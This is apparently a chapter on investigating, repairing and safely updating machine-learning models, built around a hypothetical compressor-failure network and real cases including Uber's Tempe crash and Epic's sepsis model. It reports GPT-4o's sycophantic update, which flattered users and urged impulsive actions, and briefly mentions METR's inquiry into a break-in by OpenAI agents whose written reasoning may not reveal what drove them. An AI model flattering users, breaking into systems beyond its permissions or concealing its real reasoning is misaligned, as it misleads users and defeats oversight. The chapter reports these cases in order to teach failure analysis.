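The model comes late in this order because a broken sensor is much easier to confirm than a fault in a network. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics at the firm SPRYFOX, describes a similar sequence in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* He first asks whether the error arose in training or when the finished model was running. He then looks for similar errors, checks whether the model's confidence was justified, and only then uses explanation methods. He says most teams instead log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. This is one practitioner's experience, but a team with a deadline has an obvious reason to move on when its model is right 98% of the time.

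### Eight missed failure hours

Suppose the plant had put the network into use because of its 95% test score, without the replay at a lower logging rate that exposed the shortcut. It then upgrades its data system, and the new one stores every reading once a minute, even when technicians suspect a fault. Over the next 20,000 operating hours, the plant's compressors produce 20 failure hours. At the old miss rate of 5%, the network should miss about one of them, but it misses eight. The chance of eight or more misses is

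Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000003,

where the sum runs from *k* = 8 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* hours out of 20.

That is about 3 in a million if the hours are independent. The evidence is much weaker if the hours came from only two failing bearings and all eight misses came from one of them, because a network that misses 5% of failures would miss at least one of two failures about one time in ten. The plant should investigate in either case, because one missed failure can wreck a machine.

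The plant first removes any control the network has over the load. Operators stop assuming that no alarm from the network means no fault, technicians go back to daily checks with handheld meters, and the vibration trip stays on. Engineers then copy the network's parameters, its software and the stored readings, and technicians keep the damaged bearings.

Next, the engineers run the stored inputs from the eight missed hours through a copy of the network. The copy's outputs match the stored ones, so the plant's computer was running the version they expected. If the outputs had differed, the engineers would have looked for the cause in the computer or its software before suspecting what the network had learned.

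### Faults outside the model

A model can stay the same while its answers get worse. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model, Claude, complained about the quality of its responses. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one version of Claude. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

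The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses at random among the most likely. Under some conditions, the operation that picked out the most likely words returned completely wrong results. A patch written in December 2024 for a related symptom had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the patch because they believed they had corrected the underlying cause. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe it could make it disappear.

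The case for the first cause, misrouting, is strong because Anthropic could count the misrouted requests and correct the routing. Anthropic was less certain which models the compiler fault had affected. It confirmed the fault on one small model and found complaints about another that were consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

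The investigation was slow partly because Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid the problem from the tests. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Outsiders can do little to check a company's account of a failure. After Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, this one about its coding tool, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated it but did not trust that it settled all the issues.

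The compressor's engineers suspect a similar cause, because the misses began after an upgrade to the data system. A technician checks the sensors against a handheld meter. The engineers connect one compressor to the old and new data systems for a week and compare the 40 channels, looking for swapped channels, changed units, wrong timestamps and filters that smooth out peaks. In this example, they find no difference when both systems log at the same rate.

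### Comparing the misses

A single miss might have a one-off cause, such as a loose cable that someone has since pushed back in, but with eight misses the engineers can look for a pattern. They compare the machine, sensor type, season and load in the eight failure hours that the network missed with those in the 12 it caught. In seven of the eight, a technician had already noted a suspicion in the logbook. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because technicians had suspected a fault in 75% of the old failure hours, so six out of eight would be normal.

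The engineers also check how close the network came to raising an alarm. Suppose it recommends a shutdown when its predicted probability of failure exceeds 30%. Lowering that threshold slightly would be enough to detect failures in hours that scored 25%. But five of the eight missed hours scored below 5%, so the plant could detect those only by accepting far more false alarms.

In the simplest and most useful comparison, the engineers plot each channel's readings from before and after the upgrade. Most channels look much the same, but the logging rate is now constant. The engineers suspect that the network had been using a high logging rate as a sign of failure.

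They could also run feature attribution on the network's old catches to see whether the logging rate scores highly, but a high score would only add to the suspicion. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites earlier research in which data scientists often misused interpretability tools and overtrusted the results. Later experiments with planted shortcuts give the same reason for caution.

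### Changing only the logging rate

The engineers now run the replay that the plant skipped, using the 150 old failure hours that technicians logged at the high rate. They process the readings at both rates with both the old and new data systems' software, in case the upgrade changed something besides the rate.

| Software | Catches at one reading a second | Catches at one reading a minute |
|---|---|---|
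| Old data system | 148 of 150 | 110 of 150 |
| New data system | 147 of 150 | 110 of 150 |

Lowering the rate reduces the network's catches by 37 or 38 with either software, while changing the software reduces them by at most one. This comparison avoids the weak point of the original calculation, which depended on the 20 recent hours being independent.

The engineers then make the opposite change, setting the logging-rate channel to its high value in the eight missed hours and leaving the other channels unchanged. The network now recommends a shutdown in five of those hours. When they do the same to 1,000 healthy hours, false alarms rise from 10 to 60. A high rate therefore makes the network more likely to raise an alarm even when the bearing is sound.

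The engineers still need to check whether the shortcut is large enough to explain what happened. The replay and the old hours logged at the normal rate together imply a miss rate of 24%, or about five misses in 20. At that rate, eight or more misses in 20 would occur about one time in twelve. The shortcut could account for all the misses, but they can't exclude a second, smaller fault.

Investigators can't always run such an experiment. In its August 2026 inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI agents, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had to infer the agents' motive from their actions and written reasoning. The written reasoning may leave out what determined the actions.

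### What the Tempe records could establish

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators had unusually complete records because Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) data from the whole trip and a playback of the sensor information. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses these records to reconstruct what the software did before the crash.

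In the 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact, the software kept changing its label for her. Whenever the label changed, a written rule discarded the record of where she had been, so the software often predicted that she would stay where she was. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to slow at

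19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared,

ignoring any delay in the brakes. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it had also programmed the car to hold back braking for one second in an emergency and rely on the person in the driver's seat. She had been looking down toward her phone, and the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before impact.

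Investigators could trace the braking limit, the one-second delay and the lost tracking history because engineers had written those rules. They also ruled out mechanical faults and found no evidence that the operator was tired.

The wrong labels were harder to explain. In one passage, the NTSB says that the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. But the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, so this explains the wrong prediction of her path better than the wrong label. Elsewhere, the NTSB says that any automated driving system has difficulty identifying objects. Neither reason explains what in the sensor data or the training led the software to label her a bicycle.

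The NTSB could reach its main conclusions without that answer. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that Uber should have expected such errors and should have added other layers of protection. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements to test the car's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. In these simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brakes prevented the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

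Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. That version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because the software contained six months of changes, the simulation couldn't show which change had corrected the label. Avoiding one known crash is also weak evidence that the software would avoid hitting other pedestrians.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

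A company can sometimes end a failure before it knows the cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and urging impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

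More balanced answers from the restored version are good evidence that the update was responsible, but they don't show which part of it was. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave an "early assessment" that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. These included changes involving memory and more recent data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

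To separate these causes, OpenAI could have trained versions of the model with some of the changes left out. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions, and the update contained more than three changes. OpenAI did not report such an experiment, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

OpenAI's release checks also had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. Without a specific test, a company can see that complaints have stopped but can't measure whether a new version is less sycophantic than the one it replaces. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test.

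### Choosing a repair

The rollback worked because OpenAI had changed the model and still had the earlier version. The compressor's network hasn't changed, so an older copy of it would miss the same failures. The plant could go back to the old data system instead, but it would again rely on a network that partly repeats what its technicians already suspect.

| Repair | What it would mean for the compressor | Main advantage | Main limit |
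|---|---|---|---|
| Rule around the model | Request an inspection when average vibration has risen for three days | Engineers can write and verify it quickly | Covers only signs of wear that they can describe |
| New data | Reduce old records to one reading a minute and add new failures | Removes the pattern behind the shortcut | Does nothing until engineers retrain the network |
| Retraining | Fit the parameters to the corrected records | Could improve detection at the normal rate | May change outputs that were right |
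| Direct editing | Set the 64 weights on the logging-rate channel to zero | Leaves the other parameters alone | Adds no ability to detect wear |
| Rollback | Restore the old data system | Quick, if the old system still exists | Restores the shortcut too |

Direct editing looks like the closest equivalent to correcting a line of code, but setting the network's logging-rate weights to zero would not make it any better at telling a worn bearing from a sound one. The logging rate is now constant, so the edit would only shift the input to each first-layer unit by a fixed amount. Depending on the shift, the network might raise more or fewer alarms. An engineer could edit an EBM more predictably, because its logging-rate curve is a separate term.

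Retraining on the original records would probably produce the same shortcut again, so the engineers first reduce all the old readings to one a minute. The plant uses the inspection rule until the new network is ready. The engineers write down why they added the rule, and they will test the system with it switched off before they remove it, because Anthropic's old patch had been hiding a fault that nobody knew about.

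Proving that the repair worked takes far longer than it did for the trip's timer, where a single replay was enough. The new network should detect the eight hours the old one missed, but this is weak evidence if the engineers used those hours to diagnose the fault or retrain the network. To support a miss rate below 5%, they need 59 new failure hours without a miss, which one compressor would take almost seven years to produce. They can get evidence sooner from several machines or a test rig. They should also check whether other channels reflect habits that the upgrade changed.

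### School buses after a software fix

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has had trouble showing that a repair worked. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator found most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix.

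The fix may still have had an effect. The period after it lasted almost a year, and Waymo may have had more cars on the road or people may have reported more incidents. Investigators need the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, before and after the change. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that their performance had improved materially since the update.

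The incidents may also have different causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on the NTSB's preliminary findings. Better recognition of school buses might have made the prompt unnecessary, but the immediate error was the assistant's. If Waymo counted only violations, it couldn't distinguish this incident from one in which the software ignored the bus without any input from an assistant.

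The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. The preliminary findings show the sequence of events in Austin but do not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

### What to record beforehand

The compressor's engineers could test the logging rate only because the plant had kept its individual readings. With one four-byte reading a second from each, 40 channels produce about 14 megabytes a day, or 5 gigabytes a year, which is little enough to keep in full. A raw vibration signal with 20,000 two-byte readings a second takes up about 3.5 gigabytes a day, so the plant may prefer a buffer that overwrites its oldest data unless someone saves it.

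The buffer must hold more than the last few minutes, because a missed failure sets off no alarm to prompt anyone to save the data. Thirty days of one raw signal would need about 104 gigabytes. The standard control modules in the Tempe car kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data, which may be enough for a collision but not for a bearing that wears out over weeks. NTSB investigators could still use the modules' separate record to check Uber's data.

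The plant should also record:

- the readings as they leave the sensors, and the 40 values that reach the network
- the network's output, the alarm threshold and the versions of the parameters and software
- what the screen displayed, what the operator did and the operator's reason
- every change to sensors, logging, software and maintenance, with its date and purpose
- the condition of each bearing that technicians open, whether or not there was an alarm

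If the system records both the sensor readings and the network's inputs, engineers can find errors that arise between the two. All the records need timestamps from the same clock so that engineers can tell whether the failures began before or after an upgrade.

A hospital or chatbot company must also decide in advance who may open private records after a failure. Anthropic's privacy controls protected its users but also kept engineers from seeing some of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the problem.

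The record of changes is useful before a failure too. Kapusta and colleagues recommend repeating the checks on an AI system periodically or after particular events. If the plant had treated the data-system upgrade as such an event, then before switching systems its engineers could have replayed the old failure hours at one reading per minute.

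## Updating the model without breaking what worked

The compressor's engineers have retrained the network on readings reduced to one a minute, and the plant has put the new version into use. They will have to change it again, because sensors age, the plant buys different oil and technicians fit bearings from new suppliers. When an engineer corrected the trip's timer, she could see which other functions used it and test those. But retraining can change all 6,849 of the network's parameters at once, and nobody has documented what any of them does, so nobody can list the functions that an update leaves unchanged.

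*Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for neural networks in general and adds that late corrections are costly because one change may affect everything else.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the work of keeping machine-learning systems running. *Technical debt* is a programmers' term for work that a shortcut postpones and increases. The paper's principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add or remove an input, or change the usual values of an existing one, the model may use all its other inputs differently after retraining. Changing the training settings or the choice of records can have the same effect.

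A weighted sum shows why. Suppose wear equals vibration plus oil temperature, both measured in standard deviations, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A model trained on both gives each a weight of 1. If the engineers delete oil temperature and retrain, the weight on vibration becomes

1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5,

because vibration now has to stand in for some of the missing temperature. A machine that vibrates for a harmless reason gets a score 50% higher than before, although nobody touched the vibration channel. In a neural network, the same adjustment spreads over thousands of parameters, and no simple formula predicts the result.

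Sculley and colleagues write from experience and report no measurements. "Everything" is also an overstatement. Most outputs may stay the same after an update, but engineers can't tell beforehand which ones will change.

A better model can make the whole system worse. Suppose the old network misses 10 of 200 bearing failures and the vibration trip catches nine of those, so one failure gets past both. A new network misses only six, but the trip catches two of them, so four get past both. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can happen in any system that combines several models, because the combination works well only while its parts make different mistakes.

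### Dependencies that nobody declared

Suppose a temperature sensor on a bearing has always read 3°C too high. A network trained on those readings raises an alarm at 93°C, when the bearing is really at 90°C. A technician then recalibrates the sensor without telling the engineers. When the bearing reaches 91°C, the sensor now reads 91°C, and the network raises no alarm. Sculley and colleagues point out that correcting an input can harm a model that has adapted to the error. They suggest giving the model a frozen copy of a changing input until engineers have tested the new version, though the frozen copy can go out of date.

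Other software may also depend on the network's output. For example, the stores department might have written a program that reads the failure probability from a log file and orders a spare bearing whenever it exceeds 10%. If the network's engineers don't know about this program, they could release a version that raises the same alarms but gives lower probabilities in the weeks before a failure, and the program would stop ordering bearings. Sculley and colleagues call such programs undeclared consumers. The plant can find them by restricting access to the log and seeing who asks for it back.

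Inputs that add almost nothing are a risk too. A second thermometer may improve the test score by a fraction of a percentage point, but if someone removes it, the network will receive a zero or a blank. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model without each input in turn and deleting those that make little difference.

### Feedback into the training records

Once in use, the network changes the records engineers will train its successor on. Suppose 100 bearings begin to fail over several years. The network detects 95 of them, and technicians replace those before they break. If the plant labels an hour as 1 only when a failure followed, the new records contain five failures, all of a kind the network misses, and 95 cases of real wear labelled as normal. A network trained on these records would learn to ignore the signs that the old one detected.

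The records behind the asthma rule had a similar fault, but here the model's success creates it. Sculley and colleagues suggest randomly varying some of what the system does, or keeping part of the data free from its influence. The plant can hardly leave randomly chosen worn bearings to fail, but technicians can measure the wear on every bearing they remove, and engineers can use those measurements as labels.

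Two models can also affect each other through the equipment. If one compressor's network reduces that compressor's load, a second compressor on the same pipeline may have to move more gas and vibrate more, which could set off its alarm. Engineers who study either network by itself will find nothing wrong.

### Kinds of drift

Drift can begin without anyone changing the model. If *x* stands for the sensor readings and *y* for whether a failure follows, the data have the joint distribution

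P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

*Input drift* is a change in P(x), the mix of readings. In an unusually hot summer the oil runs warmer, but a given set of readings still carries the same risk. The network may do worse because it has seen few such readings. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x), the risk for given readings. If a new supplier's bearings fail at lower vibration, readings that used to be safe no longer are.

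The overall failure rate, P(y), can also change. Suppose better maintenance halves it, from one hour in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The network still detects 95% of failure hours and still raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. But only about one alarm in 22 is now real, compared with one in 12 before, so the operators' training is out of date.

Sculley and colleagues note that people often set thresholds by hand and that retraining a model may make the old threshold invalid. The compressor's engineers should therefore choose a new threshold on held-back data each time they retrain.

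### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

*MLOps Spanning Whole Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) divides the monitoring of a running model into five kinds: drift, quality, compliance, system logs and explanations. Quality matters most to the plant, but one compressor has only about nine failure hours a year, so a fall in the detection rate could go unnoticed for a long time.

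Engineers can count alarms immediately. Sculley and colleagues recommend checking that a model predicts each outcome about as often as it occurs, a test they call surprisingly useful. The compressor's network raises far more alarms than there are failures, so engineers would compare the count with the network's normal alarm rate instead. In a 720-hour month, it should raise about eight alarms, seven of them false. It would be very unlikely to raise 20 by chance.

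The engineers can learn almost nothing about missed failures from the monthly alarm count. If the network stopped detecting failures altogether, the average would fall only from about 7.9 alarms to 7.2, and they would need more than five years of counts to notice. They can get evidence sooner from the plant's count of vibration trips that came before any alarm and its records of wear found when bearings were opened.

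They can also run stored failure hours through the live system every night. If the outputs change although nobody has updated the network, something in the software or the data connections has changed. This test would not detect the new supplier's weaker bearings, because the stored hours were recorded with the old bearings.

Checks on the inputs give the earliest warning but many false ones. If engineers test 40 independent channels each day and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one channel will raise a false alarm about one day in three. The plant should base its limits on how large a change in each channel must be to affect the network's output, which engineers can measure by altering that channel in stored data. Detectors for single unfamiliar inputs can miss a gradual shift, because it may never produce an hour that looks unusual by itself.

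### What a change in attribution scores shows

Some teams also track feature attribution over time. In a weighted sum, the usual attribution score for one input is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ),

where *w* is the weight, *x* the reading and *b* the baseline. Suppose oil temperature has a weight of 0.1 and a baseline of 60°C. If the average reading rises from 70°C to 78°C, the average score rises from 1.0 to 1.8. The weight hasn't changed, so the higher score only shows that the oil is hotter.

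The same holds for any model with frozen parameters. If the method and baseline also stay the same, a lasting change in average scores must come from the inputs. The scores can still be useful, because they give little weight to drift in channels that the network ignores. But they cannot show whether the network has become less accurate. With the new supplier's bearings, the network could miss more failures even if the readings and scores stayed the same.

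Retraining changes the network's parameters, which may change the scores in ways that are hard to interpret. If two sensors on one bearing always agree, the old network may rely on one and the new network on the other. The sensors' scores then swap, even though every recommendation stays the same.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations of AI systems to safety work in Britain's National Health Service at five points, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. The NHS has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organizations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and monitoring after release, but neither defines what evidence an AI system should supply about how it works. Under the proposal, staff monitoring a released system would track whether its attribution scores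 drift from the pattern that clinicians originally checked, and a shift would prompt a review or retraining.

The proposal's example is a simulated sepsis alarm. Attribution shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record a hazard, retrain the model and schedule regular checks of the attribution scores. Gigiu gives no figure for how much drift should trigger action, and states that nobody has tested the framework in a live NHS setting. He also accepts that SHAP scores can vary with sampling, and treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside performance tests. That is the right role for them, because retraining after every shift in the scores would expose patients to new errors when the cause might only be a change of season.

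### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had to judge a real sepsis alarm from the outside. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offered them a model that scored inpatients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a simple weighted sum, but it was proprietary. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). The model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it.

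Drift also affected the model. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched its alerts off because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused spurious alarms. In a separate study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the time COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Counting alerts was enough to reveal the problem, long before anyone could have worked out which patients had sepsis.

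Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and that Epic now advised training it on each hospital's own data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) report that, on Michigan records from before the overhaul, the old model did no better than chance once they left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Through those orders, the old model had partly repeated what staff already suspected, as the compressor network had through its logging rate.

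A weak predictor can still help if it speeds up work that staff would otherwise delay. In a randomized trial at a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the Epic alert, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. Training on local data may improve the model, but it gives each hospital a different version, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

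### Regressions behind an unchanged average

The compressor's engineers retrain their network for a new grade of oil. They test the old and new networks on 200 failure hours kept out of training, and each misses 10. The two networks may have missed entirely different hours, in which case the new one missed ten that the old one caught. Software engineers call a fault in something that used to work a *regression*.

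The measure they need is the share of cases that are newly wrong:

newly wrong share = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

Here it is 10/200, or 5%. The average hides it because

new miss rate − old miss rate = newly missed share − newly caught share,

and with 5% on both sides of the last subtraction, the difference is zero. If the two networks' misses were unrelated, they would share only half an hour on average (10 × 10 / 200), so almost complete turnover is possible. Real networks usually share more misses than that, because some failures are hard for any model.

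The measure also helps engineers judge an apparent improvement. Suppose the new network misses only six hours. If it corrected four of the old misses and made no new ones, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it corrected ten and added six, the probability is about 23%, so the evidence of improvement is much weaker. Both calculations assume the hours are independent, so they overstate the evidence if several hours came from one bearing.

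New errors also catch people unprepared. An operator who has learned that the old network is poor at cold starts watches the gauges during them, and may not be watching when the new network fails. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found in experiments that an update could make a model more accurate but make the people working with it perform worse, because its new errors didn't match what they had learned to expect.

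### Reducing new errors, and the price

Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors to the training cost:

total cost = cost on all cases + λ × cost on cases the old model got right.

With λ = 2, an error on a case that the old model got right counts three times as much as any other error. Raising λ makes the new model more likely to keep the old one's correct answers, but usually less able to correct the old one's mistakes. For a compressor network that could cut total misses from 10 to six, the results might be as follows.

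| λ | Newly missed hours | Hours both networks miss | Total missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

At λ = 2, the plant catches one fewer overall but avoids four new misses. That may be a good trade-off if operators and backups depend on the old network's strengths.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) train a new image classifier to reproduce the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model classified correctly. They report that this reduces new errors, and that using a group of networks together as the old model reduces them further without lowering accuracy. Groups help because some changes between versions come only from the random numbers used in training, and combining networks partly averages those changes out.

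The plant could also run both networks and raise an alarm if either one does. If they never miss the same failure hour, this catches all 200 failure hours, but false alarms could double to about 175 a year.

All these methods preserve the old model's right answers regardless of how it reached them. The original network caught 38 failure hours only because technicians who suspected a problem had raised the logging rate. If the engineers had penalized errors the old network hadn't made while removing that shortcut, they would have pushed the new network to rely on some other sign of the technicians' suspicions. They should leave such hours out of the penalty.

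### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a medical-device manufacturer generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every few months might have to apply each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how a manufacturer can instead submit its planned changes together with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

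The plan has three parts.

- The description of modifications sets out each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that it should cover a limited number of changes and state whether updates are automatic or manual.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
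- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

Test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. The Epic model's results at Michigan show that this check is worthwhile.

Suppose the compressor alarm were a medical device. A plan might allow yearly retraining on new failures, provided the sensors stayed the same and the network had at most 10 misses in 200 failure hours. It would not cover adding a new type of sensor or letting the network stop the machine by itself. If a retrained network missed 14, the manufacturer could drop the update and keep the old version. Releasing the update anyway would be a deviation from the plan, which the FDA says would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" and could lead to seizure or an injunction.

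A bad update can still pass fixed criteria. A network with a true miss rate of 8% has about a 7% chance of missing 10 or fewer of 200 independent hours. If the manufacturer trains ten such networks and their results are independent, at least one has about a 50% chance of passing. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each. A limit on average misses would also pass a network with ten misses that the old one didn't make, so the plan needs a separate limit on the share of hours that are newly wrong.

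Regulators regularly use these plans, whose legal basis is a 2022 US law. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and replaced it with a version dated 18 August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that some changes still need a new submission. The guidance is not binding. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) on 6 August 2026 to help regulators write their own rules.

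### Updates that a supplier chooses

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer decides to make. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many newer products are built on a language model from another company, which may update it after the product is on sale. A device may then behave differently even though neither the hospital nor the manufacturer changed anything. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers often know little about the supplier's training data or design, which makes it hard to tell whose component caused an error.

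The FDA raised the problem in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The discussion paper sets no requirements.

Buyers can ask for a contract that gives them notice of every update, time to test it, and the right to stay on the old version until they have finished. They should also regularly run their own fixed set of test cases, because a supplier may not think a change is worth announcing. With a model like the compressor's, any real difference in output on the same stored readings proves that something has changed. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the buyer has to repeat each case and check whether the share of right answers has changed.

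### A release checklist

The compressor's engineers agree on the following before they train a new version.

1. List the events that require new tests. These include any retraining, a new type of bearing, oil or sensor, a change to the data system, and an update from a supplier. The list also needs measured triggers, such as more than 15 alarms in a month, which should happen by chance less than once in ten years, or a vibration trip that acts before the network.

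2. Keep a fixed set of regression cases. It should contain past missed failures, cold starts, faulty sensors and ordinary hours that once caused false alarms. Set limits for both total misses and new ones. Even if the new network repeats all 190 of the old one's catches, the 95% upper bound on its rate of new misses among such hours is about 1.6%. Engineers who see the same cases at every update will begin to design for them, so someone else should hold a second set that they never see.

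3. Release in stages. The new network first runs unseen beside the old one, and technicians inspect the machine when the two disagree. If each raises false alarms in a different 1% of hours, that means about 14 inspections a month. The plant then uses the new version on one compressor before the others. The fixed cases remain the main evidence about missed failures, which are too rare for a staged release to test.

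4. Rehearse the rollback. Restoring the old parameters is not enough if the plant has since removed a sensor that the old network needs or changed the alarm threshold. The engineers should restore the whole earlier system on a working compressor, time how long it takes, and check that the stores department's program still works. They also need to decide who may order a rollback at night without calling a meeting.

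5. Decide when to retire the network. Reasons could include a readable model that performs as well, a bearing design for which the plant has no failure records, or a detection rate that inspections show to be below the agreed limit. After retirement, engineers should remove the old code and every connection to it. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system.

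## Handing the system and its expertise to other people

The engineer who trained the compressor network is changing jobs, and the plant's bearing specialist will soon retire. Their successors will get the parameters, the code and the stored readings, and the network will keep producing the same outputs. But unless someone teaches them, the successors won't know what errors the network tends to make or how to judge a bearing without it.

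Developers pass their knowledge of a model to the staff who maintain it, and suppliers pass theirs to the companies that run it. Experts pass some of what they know to a model through the records used to train it. People may also learn something new from a model.

### From developers to maintainers

Someone who takes over the vibration trip can learn most of what they need from its code and requirements. The network's parameters don't show why the developers made their choices, so its maintainer depends on what the developers wrote down or remember, such as which channels they tried and dropped and which hours they relabelled. Less knowledge is lost in a handover if the model is interpretable. With an EBM, a maintainer could see from the logging-rate curve that a high rate raised the predicted risk, even if nobody had mentioned it.

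Several kinds of document can preserve part of this knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues proposed one, the *model card*, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short account of a model's intended use, its limits and its test results under different conditions. A card for the first compressor network could have shown that the network caught 148 of 150 failure hours at the high logging rate, but only 42 of 50 at the normal rate.

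A dataset record describes the training data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) lists questions for the people compiling the record, including how they collected the data. At the plant, a full answer to that question would have mentioned the technicians' logging habits.

A decision log records each choice with its date, the alternatives and the reason, so that a successor doesn't remove a safeguard whose purpose everyone has forgotten. The assurance case helps a maintainer see which safety claims a change would undermine.

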